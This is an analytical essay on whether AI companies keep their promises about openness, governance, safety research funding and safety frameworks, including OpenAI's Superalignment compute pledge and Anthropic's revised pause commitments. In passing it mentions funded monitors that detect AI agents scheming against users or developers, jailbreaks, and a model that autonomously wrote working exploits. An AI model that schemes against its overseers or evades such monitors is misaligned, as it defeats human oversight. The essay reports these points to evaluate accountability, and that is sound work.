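Open weights still let people do a lot that they couldn't do through a company's website. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Several cloud companies can offer the same model and compete on price. Huang (2026) makes a similar case in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, writing that open models let startups,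 universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training every model from scratch. As Nvidia's chief executive, he had an obvious interest in the argument, but these benefits are real.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about control over different things. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how people use that model, but it still controls the next model, including whether to publish it. Giving up control is also risky, because people can modify a published model for malicious purposes and its developer can do little to stop them.

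### Meta from Llama to Muse Glimmer

Meta's record shows how much a company's openness can vary between models. In early 2023, it restricted the weights of the first Llama model to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". According to Seger and colleagues, the weights leaked a week later, making the model widely available without Meta's agreement.

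Meta released Llama 2 much more openly that July. Its licence allowed commercial use, but any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Almost every business could ignore that clause, but it covered several of Meta's largest competitors. A licence like this lets small companies build on the model while protecting the publisher from big ones. The licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's standard because it doesn't give everyone the same freedom.

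Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama in April 2026, was a closed model. Meta offered no licence to download it, and outsiders could use it only on the company's terms. People who had built products on Llama could keep their copies, but they couldn't improve the new model themselves.

In August 2026 Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that it has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with a single consumer graphics card. If compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end card. Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, whatever the size of their company. Meta can't revoke that permission from people who follow the terms. The Apache licence is a clearer commitment than the Llama 2 licence, but it covers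 only the weights and doesn't oblige Meta to publish its training code or describe its data.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay with the release. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, he argued that a small number of companies or institutions shouldn't control superintelligence, and called "a balance of power favouring people" the foundation for dealing with safety risks. He also wanted the US government to ease restrictions on training data, which he said put American open models at a disadvantage.

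Releasing a model that runs on a laptop is weak evidence that a company will keep a promise about superintelligence. Zuckerberg's promise to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's top model at the time, is a much better test. Outsiders can check whether the weights appear, how long after the model's launch, and under what licence. If Meta published only models well behind its best one, more people could develop AI, but the balance of power would stay roughly the same. If it published its best models, it would share much more power, but it could not withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous.

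### Who gets to decide

Publishing a model doesn't give the public any say in what the company builds next. A company would have to democratise governance to do that, and several say they want to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that "the benefits of, access to, and governance of" artificial general intelligence should be "widely and fairly shared". That sentence covers at least three of the four kinds of democratisation. OpenAI's 2026 call for democratic choices about self-improving AI also concerns governance.

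It is hard to identify a decision that either statement changed. The public does not elect any of the company leaders or foundation directors who have a role in OpenAI's safety decisions. OpenAI could reply that it expects governments to provide democratic control, and Seger and colleagues do list legislation and regulation among the ways to democratise governance. But then the commitment amounts to obeying the law and lobbying for particular laws, unless OpenAI also promises to wait for a democratic decision before it proceeds.

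Companies can also set up democratic procedures of their own. An open consultation is the simplest, but respondents choose themselves and may not resemble the public. A joint body of companies, academics and campaigners adds expertise, but its agreements may not be binding. Seger and colleagues say representative deliberation has a stronger claim to legitimacy. A lottery selects a group that matches the wider population, and its members hear from experts, discuss the question and make a recommendation.

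*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites two early experiments by AI companies. Meta held Community Forums, and Anthropic ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write principles for a model. The paper describes these as initial steps and proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels", with milestones that outsiders could use to judge such efforts.

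Even a representative group has little power if the company chooses the question and can ignore the answer. Suppose a company asked 1,000 randomly selected people whether its chatbot should give medical advice, and 70% said no. If the company had promised beforehand to follow the majority, it would have handed over the decision. A promise only to consider the result would have let it learn what people thought while keeping the decision for itself. The clearest evidence that a company has shared power would be a case where it followed the public's choice even though doing so cost it money, because a company that already agreed with the public could follow every recommendation without giving anything up.

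### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Much open AI development depends on the platform, which over 18 million people use to share more than 3 million models. Some of those models run on chips made by Nvidia's competitors, so Nvidia would own a platform where its competitors' customers get their software.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the deal, lists four promises: Hugging Face will stay open to the whole AI ecosystem, people will still be able to upload and download the models and datasets they choose, the platform will keep supporting other companies' chips, and nobody will need Nvidia's computing to build on it or deploy through it. Nvidia made the first three in a filing with the US financial regulator. Inside the Suits attributes the fourth to Jensen Huang's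 personal social media account, but he also made it in his post on Nvidia's corporate blog, so it is a public statement by the company, though less formal than the filing.

The distinction became more important when Huang resigned on 11 November. According to Inside the Suits, neither Nvidia's filing on his departure nor the attached press release mentions Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded, "We'll keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever" (quoted in Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, 2026). Delangue's record gives some reason to believe him. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) notes that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". DW reported that he told CNBC he wants to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia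 team", but Nvidia will be able to replace him once the sale closes.

NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites two unnamed people who say the Justice Department is also asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised continued open access then too, so its treatment of SchedMD's users is an early indication of how it might treat Hugging Face's.

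Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it has kept its word. These observations would help to settle the question:

| Promise | Evidence that Nvidia kept it | Evidence that Nvidia broke it |
|---|---|---|
| The platform stays open to the whole ecosystem | Competitors get the same terms, prices and visibility as Nvidia | Nvidia charges competitors more or ranks its own models above theirs |
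| People upload and download what they choose | Models from all developers stay available unless they break the law or neutral safety rules | Hugging Face removes or hides lawful models that compete with Nvidia's |
| Other companies' chips stay supported | New models work on rival chips about as soon and as reliably as before the sale | Hugging Face drops that support or lets it fall far behind |
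| Nobody needs Nvidia's computing | A developer can build and deploy a model without using any Nvidia hardware | An important feature works only on Nvidia's chips |

Some outcomes would be hard to classify. Nvidia could make its own chips the default choice on every page and still truthfully say that nobody has to use them. Hugging Face might also remove models because a government ordered it to. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* quotes Nvidia's warning to investors that government restrictions "may negatively impact our business and the Hugging Face platform". Such removals would make the platform less open, but they wouldn't show that Nvidia had acted in bad faith.

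Evaluators could detect subtler favouritism if they started measuring before the sale closed. They might test how many of 100 popular models run properly on Nvidia's chips and how many on AMD's, then repeat the test a year after the sale. If the figure for AMD fell from 90 to 70 while Nvidia's stayed the same, that would suggest favouritism. But AMD might have neglected its own software, so the evaluators would also need to check whether Hugging Face had cut the staff who worked on AMD support or delayed AMD's fixes. Inside the Suits plans to check the promises at closing and again a year later. However, Nvidia set no end date for its promises, and it may have more reason to favour its own chips later if its competitors' chips improve.

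## What changes when a company pays for safety research?

A promise to pay for safety research should be easier to check than a promise of openness, because anyone with the right records can count money and computer chips. It is harder to tell whether researchers who depend on a company judge it leniently.

When a company pays for safety research, the public could end up with a misleading picture even if every researcher is honest and the company never asks anyone to change a result. The company can choose the questions, control access to data and computing power, decide what to publish, hire and dismiss researchers, and renew the funding or let it run out.

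### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave itself four years and, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute means computing power, which mostly comes from specialised chips. Safety researchers need a lot of it because they often have to train and run large models to see whether a method works.

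The team lasted about ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Kahn (2024) then reported in *Fortune*, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned this team down.

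Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to him. However, Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", so the account doesn't rest on anonymous sources alone.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because one source said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. The table shows what each would mean if OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips (an invented figure) by July 2023.

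| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 2,000 chips | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% in each year, adding up to 20% | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 |

In the first year, the team would get ten times as many chips under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before disbanding it and still have been on schedule. The pledge also covered only computing power "secured to date", so it would not grow as OpenAI added chips after July 2023. If OpenAI had later grown to 40,000 chips, even the full 2,000 would have been only 5% of its total.

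OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI and wrote that it expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute, so it could also have counted chips those teams used toward the pledge. But most readers in 2023 would have taken the pledge to mean that the new team was getting a large and immediate share of OpenAI's computing power, and there is fairly strong evidence that the team did not get one.

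The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Refusing the team chips was enough to stop those projects without anyone having to forbid them.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever then lost his board seat and stopped working at the company, so the team lost the person best able to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's resources depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues. If the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI may never have planned how to deliver what it promised. Either way, a binding budget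 would have protected the team better than a public announcement.

### Questions, publication and jobs

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism by describing a different research agenda, which put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful ones safe. They may have been right, since researchers can learn a lot from a real model. But less than a year earlier, OpenAI had presented the safety of future models as a critical problem, and its leaders could change priorities without persuading anyone outside the company.

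An outside advisory body doesn't necessarily have more control over its agenda. Google dissolved its 2019 advisory council after about a week in response to employee protests, rather than to silence critics. But the council had too little protection to ensure that it lasted long enough to examine anything.

A company that controls which results are published can mislead readers without writing anything false. Suppose its researchers test ten safeguards and find that five work. If the company publishes the five successes and one of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 83% (five out of six) when the real rate was 50%. Each of the six papers could be excellent, and readers would still need to know about the other four tests to spot the problem.

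Companies can also restrict what researchers say after they leave. Kahn reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. If they broke the agreement or acknowledged that it existed, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. They had been told they would also lose their shares if they refused to sign. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

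A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Someone with $1 million in shares who saw a 5% chance of losing them by speaking openly would face an expected loss of $50,000. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for this reason. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, faults Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

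Dismissal is the most direct form of control over staff, and it also affects the employees who remain. When Google fired Timnit Gebru in 2020, her colleagues in AI ethics could infer that upsetting their employer was risky, whether or not the firing was justified.

Facebook can't dismiss the staff of the university ethics institute it funded in Munich, but it can decline to give more money. A director who hopes for a second grant may avoid a project that would annoy the donor, who may never hear of it. This kind of influence is the hardest to document because it produces no refused request or rejected paper.

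### The AI Safety Fund

Companies can reduce these problems by letting someone else hand out their money. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropic donors to create the AI Safety Fund, with a little over $10 million, through the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund and announced that an advisory board with a range of perspectives would help set its priorities. In 2024 the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the fund as independently administered.

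That separation ended after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing and the Forum began managing the money itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Member companies have representatives on the Forum's operating board and pay for its work through their fees, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The change therefore brought the companies closer to the grant decisions, though apparently nobody set out to make the fund less independent. An arrangement that depends on one outside organisation ends if that organisation closes, unless the founders have agreed on a replacement.

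The second round of grants came in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. That is an average of at least $450,000 each, which could pay a small team for a year or two. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users or developers. It is now also an embedded evaluator at OpenAI.

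The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as fake images. Most of these topics overlap with the risks in companies' own safety frameworks. Judging by the titles, none of the 11 projects examines whether AI companies follow those frameworks. Perhaps nobody proposed such a project, or perhaps applicants guessed what an industry fund would want.

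The Forum's announcement named the winners and their projects, but not the reviewers, the size of each grant or the terms on publication. Meridian was running the fund when the fund called for proposals in late 2024, and the Forum had taken over by the time it announced the results. An outsider therefore can't tell who made the final choices. This makes it hard to rule out that a company steered a grant, though it doesn't show that one did.

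### The Anthropic Institute

In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic brought its research on AI's effects together inside the company. It launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, combines a team that tests the limits of Anthropic's models, a team that studies how people use AI, and a team of economists. It has around 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

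Anthropic promised that the institute would report candidly on what it learned, using information that only the builders of the most advanced AI have. In the same announcement, it gave no budget, described no separate board, and didn't say whether researchers could publish a finding that the company's leaders wanted to hold back. On the public evidence, the institute is an internal team with a new name and a wider remit. Its staff may well be independent-minded, though they have no published guarantee of independence to rely on. Two of the first hires are a professor on leave from the University of Virginia and a fellow at Yale Law School, whose academic reputations give them some reason to resist pressure.

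Anthropic expanded its public policy team on the same day. That team works on subjects where the company already has a position, including export controls and rules on model safety. This suggests a test of the institute's candour. If it publishes for several years and none of its findings make the policy team's work harder, outsiders should start to wonder why. A report that undercut something Anthropic was lobbying for would be good evidence that the researchers are free to publish what they find.

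### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has far more money than any other body here. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It also formally controls OpenAI, because it appoints and can remove all the company's directors.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending so far is much smaller. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, but *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026) notes that it gave no time frame. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take at least 25 years.

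Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but he didn't name the recipients or give the terms. Safety research will receive only part of this money, because the programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. He didn't say how much would go to each. On 1 October 2026 the foundation still linked to this essay as the latest news on the programme.

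Even so, $130 million is about 13 times the size of the whole AI Safety Fund and far more than OpenAI's non-profit granted in 2024, which was $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists two safety grants in that total: $1 million to a safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research. Support can also shrink quickly, so a researcher planning a ten-year project would want to know what protects the funding. The non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit business.

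The foundation's independence from the company is doubtful because largely the same people govern both. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported in June that every foundation director but one also had a vote on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, an academic who chairs the foundation's safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano on the same terms. Altman, the company's chief executive, is a director of the foundation, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI.

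The foundation also has a financial conflict of interest, because nearly all its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A 1% fall in the company's value would cost it about $1.3 billion, which is ten times the resilience grants and more than the minimum it planned to spend in a year. If a grantee discovered something that frightened OpenAI's customers, the foundation could lose far more than it had paid for the research. Its directors may be willing to accept such a loss for the mission, but the foundation still has a financial incentive to avoid it. It could weaken that incentive by gradually selling shares and investing the money elsewhere, or by paying for safety research through a body that owns no OpenAI shares.

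### Why a funding link doesn't prove bias

All these arrangements give companies opportunities to influence research, but that doesn't prove that any company has done so. Even a clear difference between company-funded and other research can have an innocent explanation.

Company-funded studies of AI safeguards can report more successes than other studies because they examine different problems, and this can look like bias in the results. Suppose safeguards work 90% of the time against simple attacks and 40% of the time against sophisticated ones, whoever pays for the study. If 100 company-funded studies include 80 on simple attacks and 20 on sophisticated ones, we would expect the safeguards to work in 72 + 8 = 80 of them. If 100 studies without company money include 40 on simple attacks and 60 on sophisticated ones, we would expect the safeguards to work in 36 + 24 = 60.

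In this example every study is sound, and it would be unfair to dismiss one because a company paid for it. Together, though, the studies could still mislead a reader who took 80% as the chance that a safeguard would stop a serious attacker. If the companies had picked the simple attacks because they expected good results, their funding would have influenced the results through the choice of what to test. An evaluator therefore has to compare the studies' questions as well as their conclusions, and find out who chose the questions.

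Companies may also fund researchers who already agree with them. A company that thinks testing can make AI safe will naturally give grants to people who test models. Their views would match the company's even though the money changed nobody's mind. The grants could still shift the field, because researchers with other views would have less money to hire students and run experiments.

Paying researchers doesn't reliably make them agree with the company either. OpenAI was paying Leike when he came to think it was neglecting safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, told a reporter that he quit after losing trust in the company's leaders. But both made these criticisms as they left, so they are weak evidence of how freely current employees can speak.

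Better evidence would come from comparing similar researchers who did and didn't get the money. The AI Safety Fund had over 100 applicants for 11 grants. If the reviewers ranked them, an evaluator could compare the applicants just above the cut-off with those just below, who were probably similar in quality and research interests. If the funded applicants later became noticeably less critical of AI companies than the unfunded ones, the grant would be a plausible cause. With so few grants the result would be weak, but larger programmes such as the OpenAI Foundation's could support a proper study if they kept the rankings and let researchers use them.

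### What only the companies can study

Refusing all company money would also damage safety research. The most important models to study are often ones that the public can't use yet, and a company can examine a model during training, when it can still change course. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* argues that some research needs access to the most advanced models and large amounts of compute, which independent researchers often lack. This argument is self-interested, since OpenAI decides how much access to give, but it is right about the present situation. Superalignment's difficulties show how much this research depends on chips even inside a company.

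Companies have also published findings that made their own products look dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and web browser. The system also wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Outsiders couldn't have found this out before release without Anthropic's help, and defenders needed to know about it.

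A company's report that its model can find thousands of flaws is bad news, but it is also advertising, because it shows that the model is very capable. It is therefore weaker evidence of candour than a finding with no commercial upside, such as a report that the company's safeguards fail against a common attack or that its monitoring missed a serious incident. Findings with no commercial upside are especially worth looking for when judging a safety body by its publications.

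Company money can also produce tools that others use to check the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a test of virology skills that the non-profit SecureBio developed with support from the AI Safety Fund. The test helps show whether an AI model could assist with dangerous work on viruses. A high score would therefore be unwelcome to the companies that helped pay for the test.

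Some arrangements keep more distance between the company and the researcher. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. If the institute chooses the projects, researchers have less reason to please OpenAI. But the fund doesn't give them access to OpenAI's unreleased models, so a fund like this complements company research rather than replacing it.

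### Records that would show how independent a body is

Public documents usually show how much a company says it will spend. US non-profits also have to file tax returns, which is how journalists learned about the OpenAI non-profit's grants in 2024. But Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP's reporters that these forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its mission. To judge whether a safety body is independent, an outsider would need more:

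- **Its governing documents.** These should state who appoints and removes the head, who can close the body, and what happens if an outside administrator leaves. They would show, for instance, whether Anthropic's leaders could dissolve its institute tomorrow.
- **Resources promised, requested and delivered.** For compute, this means chip-hours per quarter with a fixed definition of the total, plus a log of refused requests. A money budget alone would not have revealed Superalignment's problem.
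- **A register of projects, written when each one starts.** It should record who proposed the question and whether the work was published, abandoned or withheld, with reasons. Evaluators could then count the missing studies as well as the published ones.
- **Publication terms.** A grant agreement or staff policy might let the company read a paper for 30 days to remove security details. It should not let the company block a paper because the conclusion is embarrassing.
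- **Employment and exit agreements.** Evaluators need the actual text, including any link between silence and shares, and should be able to speak privately to people who have left.
- **Financial interests and renewal decisions.** The body should disclose what share of its income comes from AI companies, whether the people choosing grants own shares in them, and why it ended or renewed each grant.

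Companies could fairly object to publishing all of this, because a detailed register could reveal unreleased products and current compute figures would interest competitors. They could show the sensitive parts to an outside reviewer in confidence and publish the rest after a delay. Older records are less sensitive, so OpenAI could still publish how many chip-hours Superalignment requested and received between July 2023 and May 2024, along with the total it used to calculate the 20%. Competitors would learn little about its current models from those figures, and the public could see how much of the pledged computing power reached the team.

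## Have companies kept their safety promises?

A safety promise can end in four ways. The company can keep it, break it, or avoid doing either by revising it before it comes due. Or the wording can be so vague that nobody can tell whether the company kept it. OpenAI's computing pledge was hard to judge because nobody had said how to count the 20%, but many other safety promises are clearer.

Most of the arguments are about promises that companies later revised. Suppose a company promises in 2023 to stop training if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready, then drops the promise in 2026 as its models get close to that point. The company never broke the promise while it was in force, but an employee who joined because of it can no longer rely on it just as it was about to matter.

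### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these promises.

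They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, and the whole team settled any disagreements. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum. IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI scored between about 37% and 53%. Apple scored 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

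The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average score was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got two of the three available points. The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but with eleven companies at zero and none above two points, it can't be higher than about 21%.

A company could guard its weights well and still score zero here if it published nothing about it. That wouldn't break its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Secrecy is also more reasonable for security than for most subjects. Still, for each of the three security questions, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

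The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies kept their promise to report their models' capabilities, but they would presumably have done so anyway because it helps to sell the models.

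Vague wording was a problem throughout. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about a quarter, and Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core reason. One vague commitment was "empowering trust and safety teams", for which only Google and Inflection got the point. A company and its critics will disagree more often than two researchers who have the same documents and no stake in the answer.

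### The Seoul deadline

Each signatory of the Seoul commitments also promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which is much easier to check. Six had published nothing by December 2025. In one of the industry's clearest broken promises, two of those six, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), still had no full framework about sixteen months after the deadline, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index in June 2026.

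Mistral objects to the index more generally. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them can build in the safety controls they need. That might be a good reason for Mistral's framework to differ from OpenAI's, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

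Besides publishing a framework, the signatories promised to set out what happens when a model reaches a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. If that's right, xAI met the requirement to publish a framework, but the framework doesn't serve its purpose.

### Anthropic's pause pledge, before and after

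Anthropic has kept some of the promises in its policy, broken others and revised others. The main promise it kept was to apply a set of protections called ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections guard against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by attackers other than states. Anthropic turned them on in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low.

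This is also one of the few cases with direct testimony about whether a commitment changed what a company did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). The work needed help from many busy teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he isn't neutral. But he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which suggests he wasn't only promoting the policy.

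The breaches Anthropic has admitted are small. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The second lapse seems more important to me, because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged that neither had created much risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

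The main change was to Anthropic's promise to pause training. When it launched its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). By May 2025, the promise was more specific. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, Anthropic wrote that if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

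Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The strongest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could for instance compress two years of AI progress into one:

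- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards.** Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic builds such a model while a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic would have no commitment to delay, because its lead is small and the rival isn't being careful. This is roughly when the old promise would have been hardest for Anthropic to keep and when outsiders would most have wanted it kept. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

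The old promise had exceptions, though. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle. In their view, the new policy changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't follow, and now it starts with modest ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

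The timing of some revisions is awkward for Anthropic. In May 2025, the same month it turned on the ASL-3 protections, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such people, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. That ability was a threshold in its policy, and crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later.

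Anthropic had published a report on that risk for its newest model anyway, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. Still, an outside evaluator should closely examine any revision made just before the old wording would have required substantial effort.

### The same retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. The institute urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" and says it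 is unclear who at the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the board. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so I'd give their characterizations slightly less weight. But anyone with the old and new documents can check whether a company has changed its wording.

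The institute also lists the same four companies among those that once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Should companies be free to revise their promises?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger depends on every developer. If it stopped and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) also describes practical problems in its announcement of the new policy. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. A company that paused on such evidence would struggle to persuade others to join it. Governments have also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it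 once considered may be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND says that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had made a more general case for revision over a year earlier in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024). He points out that risk management in other industries took decades to mature. A nuclear regulator can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core because it knows what it is looking for. Nobody can study accidents involving AI systems that don't exist yet, and by the time they do exist it may be too late to start developing risk management. So he thinks AI companies should develop their frameworks as they develop products, by releasing a rough version early, finding out what's wrong with it and fixing it. He suggests that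 critics worry less about a framework's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether it ever answers the open questions.

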